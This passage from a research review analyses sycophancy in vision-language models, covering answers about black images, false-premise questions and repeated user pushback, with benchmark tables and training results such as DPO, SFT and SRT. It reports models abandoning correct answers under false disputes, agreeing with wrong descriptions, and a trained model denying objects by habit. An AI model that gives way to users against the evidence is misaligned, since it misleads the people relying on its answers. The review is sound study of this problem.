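Hong and Quan call it visual sycophancy when a model answers a question about a black image even though it has registered the black image (LAD of at least 1.5) and its output depends on what it sees (VNS of at least 1.0). Across nine models, this occurred in 28.1% of cases. The rate varied little by question type, from 25.1% for spatial questions to 29.3% for complex reasoning, but widely by model, from 0.9% in Qwen3-VL-32B to 71.8% in Pixtral-12B. This looks more like a general tendency of each model than a weakness with particular claims. But a black image hides every kind of fact equally, so the test can't show whether the same holds for false details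 in a clear picture.

The blind shortcut rate can include true answers. In one published example, the model correctly answers that there are no skis in a black image, but this counts as a shortcut because the model doesn't mention that the image is black.

### What the preference pairs taught

Hong and Quan tried both forms of DPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the same $\beta$ and learning rate as in FINER. In the first attempt, the preferred answer was the model's response to the original image, and the rejected answer was its response to the black one. Training on 3,087 such pairs lowered overall accuracy only from 72.1% to 71.1%, but it raised the blind shortcut rate from 45.8% to 99.7%, meaning the model now answered nearly every question about a black image.

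Hong and Quan conclude that the model memorized the preferred kind of text without learning to use the image. How they chose the training pairs suggests a more specific explanation. They selected them with an early version of their test, which misclassified explicit refusals as visual sycophancy. By their corrected figures, about 65% of the cases it flagged for this model were refusals. If the training pairs were similar, most of the rejected answers said something like "The image is completely black", and DPO trained the model not to say that.

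The other measures fit this explanation. CS rose from 1.42 to 4.00, so refusals became much less likely relative to the model's own answers. LAD rose from 3.85 to 9.04. Because LAD is a difference, it rises if training makes refusals extremely unlikely with ordinary images and only somewhat less likely with black ones, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the model became better at noticing black images.

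This failure may not require DPO, since the model that Ahmed and colleagues trained only on valid images also answered every question about a blank image. Models can also learn from preference pairs without using the images. In *mDPO* (2024), a model trained on 10,000 pairs with the images removed did about as well on a hallucination test as one trained with them. FINER's successful pairs avoided this problem by including true and false versions of each question.

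In their other attempt, Hong and Quan trained the model to prefer answers with successful step-by-step reasoning over its original wrong answers. Accuracy rose by 24.0 points on complex reasoning but fell to 61.4% overall. On hallucination questions it fell from 85.4% to 46.3%, slightly worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions. Hong and Quan report that the model became uniformly cautious on yes-or-no questions about objects, as if "no" were always the safer answer.

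Yet the model became less cautious in another test, which replaced the original image with a different one. The share of responses that asserted objects implied by the question but missing from the new image rose from 15.1% to 49.2%. The model had apparently learned to deny objects in direct questions while accepting more of them when a question assumed they were there, whereas a general habit of checking the image would have improved its answers to both kinds of question.

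Neither attempt tests transfer between false premises, because the pairs weren't built around false premises. They show that DPO can change which answers a model prefers without making it rely more on the image, and that overall accuracy can almost completely hide the damage. The shared heads in Rudman and colleagues' experiment would give training a useful target, but only if the model can't learn the training pairs more easily in some other way.

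## From a single false question to repeated user pushback

In the experiments so far, the false claim was part of the question. In pushback, the user disputes the model's answer after it is given, without offering evidence, like the user who insists that there are three women in the café photograph.

A habit of checking claims against the image would help a model resist false pushback, but a model can also resist by repeating its earlier answer, which is now part of the conversation. This fails when the user is right and the model is wrong. A fair test therefore needs correct disputes as well as false ones, just as a test of false premises needs matching true ones. A model that keeps a wrong answer after the user corrects it has a fault much like the over-rejection of true presuppositions after HalluVL-DPO training.

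### Training against misleading hints

In *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025) built their test from 11 parts of MME, the yes-or-no benchmark also used in the LRV-Instruction experiments. The questions cover existence, counts, positions, colours and text in images, as well as tasks such as calculation and translation. Each question appears once without an opinion and six times with one. Four of those six versions add a tentative hint, which can be right or wrong, to the question. In the other two, the conversation already contains an answer, and the user writes, "I don't think that's right. Please answer again."

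The researchers first used SFT on examples in which the user was misleading but the model still gave the true answer. The table shows the results for this method and their alternative, SRT. The rates appear to combine hints and disputes.

| Model | Training | Right answers changed after a misleading opinion (%) | Wrong answers changed after a correct opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 13.00 | 34.39 |
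| Qwen2-VL-7B | SFT | 0.55 | 6.18 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | SRT | 3.47 | 28.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 19.34 | 41.73 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | SFT | 0.55 | 2.17 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | SRT | 6.61 | 25.2 |

SFT eliminated almost all harmful changes and most of the useful ones. The trained LLaVA scored between 1,319 and 1,333 out of 2,200 in all seven versions of the test, whether the user was right, wrong or silent. Before training, its scores ranged from 952 to 1,867.

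Pi and colleagues explain this as a shortcut in which the model favours its original response, but LLaVA seems to have answered the question afresh, ignoring both the earlier answer and the user's objection. In one version of the test, the answer already in the conversation is wrong. A model that stuck to that answer would score close to zero, but LLaVA scored 1,332.5.

The training data made it easy to learn to ignore the user, because doing so was right in every example. More data of the same kind didn't help much. Qwen2-VL-7B corrected only 2.55% of its wrong answers after 8,000 examples and 6.18% after 30,000.

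### Describing the image before answering

Sycophantic Reflective Tuning (SRT) trains the model to describe the image, then consider whether the user's opinion is misleading or corrective, and then answer. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples, which include both kinds of opinion.

The description comes first because models change their answers under pushback less often when the facts are in text. When Pi and colleagues replaced images with written descriptions that contained the answer, Qwen2-VL-7B's flip rate fell from 8.68% to 2.08%. Reducing the images to a quarter of their resolution raised the rate slightly, from 10.97% to 12.24% on the full test. This fits the earlier finding that models accept false counts more often when they are less sure of the true number.

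SRT kept most of Qwen2-VL-7B's useful answer changes and removed nearly three quarters of the harmful ones. Whether it is the best choice depends on how often users are right when they disagree. By the rates in the table, Qwen2-VL-7B would give more right answers with SRT than with SFT if users were right in more than about 11% of disagreements, and more than with no training if they were right in fewer than about 63%.

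Part of SRT's advantage over SFT could come from its more balanced data, but the reflection stage, in which the model considers the user's opinion, also seems to matter. When Pi and colleagues removed it, Qwen2-VL-7B corrected only 10.22% of its wrong answers, compared with 28.86% for full SRT. Prompting the untrained model to follow the same stages didn't work, because it then changed 35.10% of its right answers. The extra reasoning also increased the time needed to answer 1,200 questions from 2 minutes 9 seconds to 7 minutes 39 seconds.

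None of this tests transfer to a new kind of dispute, because the training data included both hints and two-round disputes. The MME questions were new, but the training sources covered everyday photographs, charts, documents and diagrams. Some parts of MME, such as questions about computer code, have no obvious counterpart in those sources. Pi and colleagues report only totals for the trained models, so we can't tell whether the models improved on those parts.

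### Correct disputes that don't give the answer

MM-SY, an older benchmark, is a better test of whether a model accepts a correction because it has checked the image. *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses 150 questions from each of ten categories, including object presence, counts, colours and positions. The model chooses from four options, and the user then asks it to switch to a particular wrong one. LLaVA-1.5 gave in about 95% of the time, and GPT-4V 31% to 57% of the time, depending on the user's tone.

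Models differed in which kinds of correct answer they gave up most readily. When the user objected forcefully, GPT-4V gave up 81.3% of its correct counts but 56.0% of its correct attributes. BLIP-2 gave up correct answers about colour most readily. Repeating the objection made little difference. Five rounds raised the rate at which models gave up correct answers by less than 5 percentage points in the three models tested this way.

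They then trained models on dialogues in which the model rejects false disputes and accepts correct ones. SFT used 1,000 such dialogues mixed into LLaVA's ordinary training data, and DPO used 10,000. The final version of the study (2025) adds results for InternVL-1.5-26B and a test in which the user correctly says an answer is wrong without giving the right one.

| Model | Training | Gave way to a false dispute (%) | Corrected itself when given the answer (%) | Corrected itself without being given it (%) |
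|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 94.6 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | SFT | 25.4 | 42.1 | 24.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | 5.4 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| InternVL-1.5-26B | None | 90.6 | 98.6 | 33.0 |
| InternVL-1.5-26B | SFT | 18.2 | 19.2 | 16.0 |
| InternVL-1.5-26B | DPO | 13.2 | 29.7 | 35.2 |

The untrained LLaVA accepted nearly every correct answer that a user gave it but could hardly ever find one by itself, so its willingness to be corrected came almost entirely from a tendency to agree with the user. DPO removed this tendency without teaching LLaVA to find correct answers itself. SFT did better, because LLaVA then found the right answer by itself in about a quarter of cases.

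The evidence that InternVL does best after DPO is weak. A model that replaced each wrong answer with a random choice from the other three options would be right a third of the time, about as often as InternVL was before and after training. InternVL had also answered only about 100 of the 1,500 questions wrongly, so the rise from 33.0% to 35.2% could easily be chance.

As with SRT, the training covered the kinds of question used in the test. The training dialogues came from the same collection as the test but used different questions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't evaluate how well their methods generalize, and they would like to add unseen tasks. Researchers could use MM-SY to test this by leaving counting out of the training dialogues and then disputing the model's counts. Repeating this for each of the other categories would produce a transfer matrix for pushback.

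Both kinds of training increased attention to the image in LLaVA's upper layers, which hints at a shared mechanism. When the researchers increased that attention directly, without training, LLaVA gave way to 64.4% of false disputes instead of 94.6%, and found the right answer by itself in 10.3% of cases instead of 3.0%. If resisting pushback depends on using the image more, the same change might help with false questions. But the effect was small in BLIP-2, which also became worse at correcting itself.

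*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) describes a later method for text-only models that weakens attention to the user's pressure while strengthening attention to relevant information. In two-turn dialogues that combined a false claim with information that should change the model's answer, models updated correctly 13.2 points more often with this method than with the best prompt.

### The same false description, seven times

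A user may keep describing an image wrongly after the model has corrected them, without openly disputing the correction. FPCO-Dialog, which Ma and colleagues released in September 2026, tests this with 1,080 images and a ten-turn dialogue about each. In the first three turns, the user describes an object correctly. In the last seven, the user asks further questions about it with one detail wrong, such as calling a train a bus.

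The error can concern the object's identity, an attribute or its location, with 360 images for each. Identity errors resemble the confusable objects in PVFH-Bench, since the image contains a similar object with a different name. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judge whether each reply corrects the error, and the correction rate is the average of their verdicts. Across 20 models and all seven false turns, the rate was about 56% for identity, 41% for attributes and 15% for location.

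Some models corrected the error less often the longer it continued. The table shows correction rates, in percent, at the first and last false turns.

| Model | Identity | Attribute | Location | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.6 → 96.2 | 75.4 → 78.0 | 24.6 → 23.3 | 64.5 → 65.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.7 → 89.6 | 68.3 → 64.5 | 24.6 → 19.9 | 61.5 → 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.8 → 36.4 | 42.9 → 35.3 | 11.6 → 8.4 | 36.8 → 26.7 |
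| GPT-5 | 12.9 → 15.1 | 7.6 → 9.0 | 1.5 → 0.5 | 7.3 → 8.3 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 17.6 → 4.3 | 9.3 → 1.9 | 13.6 → 2.6 | 13.5 → 3.0 |

Ten of the 20 models lost more than 5 points between the first and last false turns, and the largest loss was 15.93 points. GPT-5.4's rate for identity errors fell mostly over the first few repetitions and then levelled off. A model may omit a correction because it has already given one. It may also repeat whatever it did in its previous reply. The rates for each turn can't distinguish between these explanations, but individual dialogues could show whether the models that stop correcting had corrected the error earlier.

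The differences between models aren't a simple measure of ability either. GPT-5 corrected far fewer errors than the older GPT-4.1, but it may have detected many of them and answered the question without correcting them.

The low rate for location depends partly on how the errors were written. Ma and colleagues wrote two new sets of errors for 30 images and tested three models on them. Location still had the lowest rate, but it averaged 58.6%, well above any model's rate on location errors in the main test. Identity averaged 75.3% and attributes 73.1%. The difference between identity and attributes also depended on the wording.

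Models objected only about 1% of the time on the first three turns, where the descriptions are true. This is reassuring, but those turns always come before the false ones, so a model that started objecting to everything after the fourth turn would still get a perfect score on them. Adding a few true descriptions at the end of each dialogue would test for this.

FPCO-Dialog is a useful intermediate test because it places false descriptions like those in single questions within a continuing conversation, as in pushback. However, it involves no training, the user never comments on the model's replies, and there are no false counts or misquoted text.

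### How a user's claim changes the reasoning

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) directly compared early and late pressure in *Talked Out of the Truth*. They tested five models that reason before answering, using questions about clocks, pathology images, mathematical figures and social stereotypes. They kept only the questions that a model had first answered correctly. The user's wrong claim came either with the question in a new conversation or after the model had given its reasoning and answer. The table shows how often the model adopted the wrong answer, averaged over five ways of phrasing the pressure.

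| Model | Claim came with the question (%) | Claim came after the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 43.4 | 44.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.0 | 23.6 |
| Mistral-Small-4 | 59.6 | 54.5 |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 36.9 | 10.8 |

If resistance to both kinds of pressure came from one ability, the models should rank similarly in both columns. But while Grok and Claude gave way about equally often when the claim came with the question, Claude gave way almost five times as often as Grok when it came afterwards. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) cites research on text-only models to suggest that repeated challenges are a distinct and harder problem than agreement in a single turn. These results support the view that the problems are distinct, but not that pushback is always harder.

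Simply stating the wrong answer was the most effective form of pressure. It succeeded 57.9% of the time when it came with the question and 51.7% when it came afterwards. Claims of authority or wide agreement worked less often, and for most of the models, expressions of great confidence did too. Models therefore don't seem to give way mainly because the user sounds convincing.

Islam and colleagues also had language models judge whether the tested models gave in to the user in their reasoning, and whether the first change was in the reading of the image, the calculation or only the final answer. The models gave in about as often in their reasoning as in their answers. Gemini, for example, gave in 17.9% of the time in its reasoning and 17.0% in its answers when the claim came with the question.

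To test whether the reasoning influenced the answer, the researchers gave models back the reasoning they had produced without pressure. On the mathematical figures, 79.2% of the wrong answers then became right again. This is good evidence that the answer follows the written reasoning, but weaker evidence that pressure changes what a model sees, because the restored reasoning already contained the steps to the right answer. A model could keep the same internal information about the image and describe it differently to suit the user.

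The pathology questions produced the worst result. After answering them, one model gave in to pushback in its reasoning 95.7% of the time. Each question has two possible answers, so a model that can't interpret the image still gets half of them right by guessing. Some of the abandoned answers were probably lucky guesses, and dropping a guess is a smaller failure than dropping something the model could see clearly.

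### Whether either kind of training helps with the other

No published experiment appears to have trained a vision-language model on single false questions and then measured its flip rate under pushback, or done the reverse. SRT comes close, but its training data contained both forms.

The closest direct evidence comes from text-only models. Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, trained models using GRPO with a five-part reward that included one part for resisting pressure and one for following the evidence provided. The trained models also became less likely to agree when a user suggested an answer in the question, by at most 17 points, although the training hadn't included that form of pressure. Resistance can therefore carry over from one form of pressure to another, but a text-only model doesn't have to check anything against an image.

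Comparisons between existing vision-language models give less reason for optimism. In *To Agree or To Be Right?*, Aranya and Desai (2026) tested six models on 1,151 medical questions, some with messages such as "A senior radiologist disagrees with your assessment." Qwen3-VL-8B had the best hallucination score on all three datasets but never kept its answer under every form of pressure. IDEFICS2 had a much worse hallucination score, but on one dataset it kept 30.3% of its correct answers under every form of pressure, the best result on that dataset.

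The six models differ in many ways, so they can't show that improving one ability harms the other, as Aranya and Desai imply by calling this a trade-off. Their hallucination score also measures how uncertain a model's output is when the image is blurred, not how many false statements it makes. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), another study of medical models, reports that the stability of a model's verdict is independent of how much the model relies on the image. Both results suggest that a model can be good at using images and still give way to users.

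Testing transfer from false questions to pushback would take fairly little work, because models trained to correct questions about absent objects already exist. Researchers would only have to dispute the models' answers, and include some correct disputes to check whether the models also reject valid corrections. The benchmark in *PENDULUM* (Rahman, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) might serve as an intermediate step. It has about 2,000 questions, each with one correct and one false hint, and many concern counts or text in images.

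Comparing false claims that an object is present with false claims that one is absent would be especially informative. Training on absent objects teaches a model to say that something isn't there. That response could help when a user insists that there is a dog in the café photograph, but it would be wrong when the user denies that there is a bicycle, since the photograph shows one. A model that had learned to check the image would resist both claims, while one that had learned to deny objects would resist the first and might accept the second more readily than it did before training.
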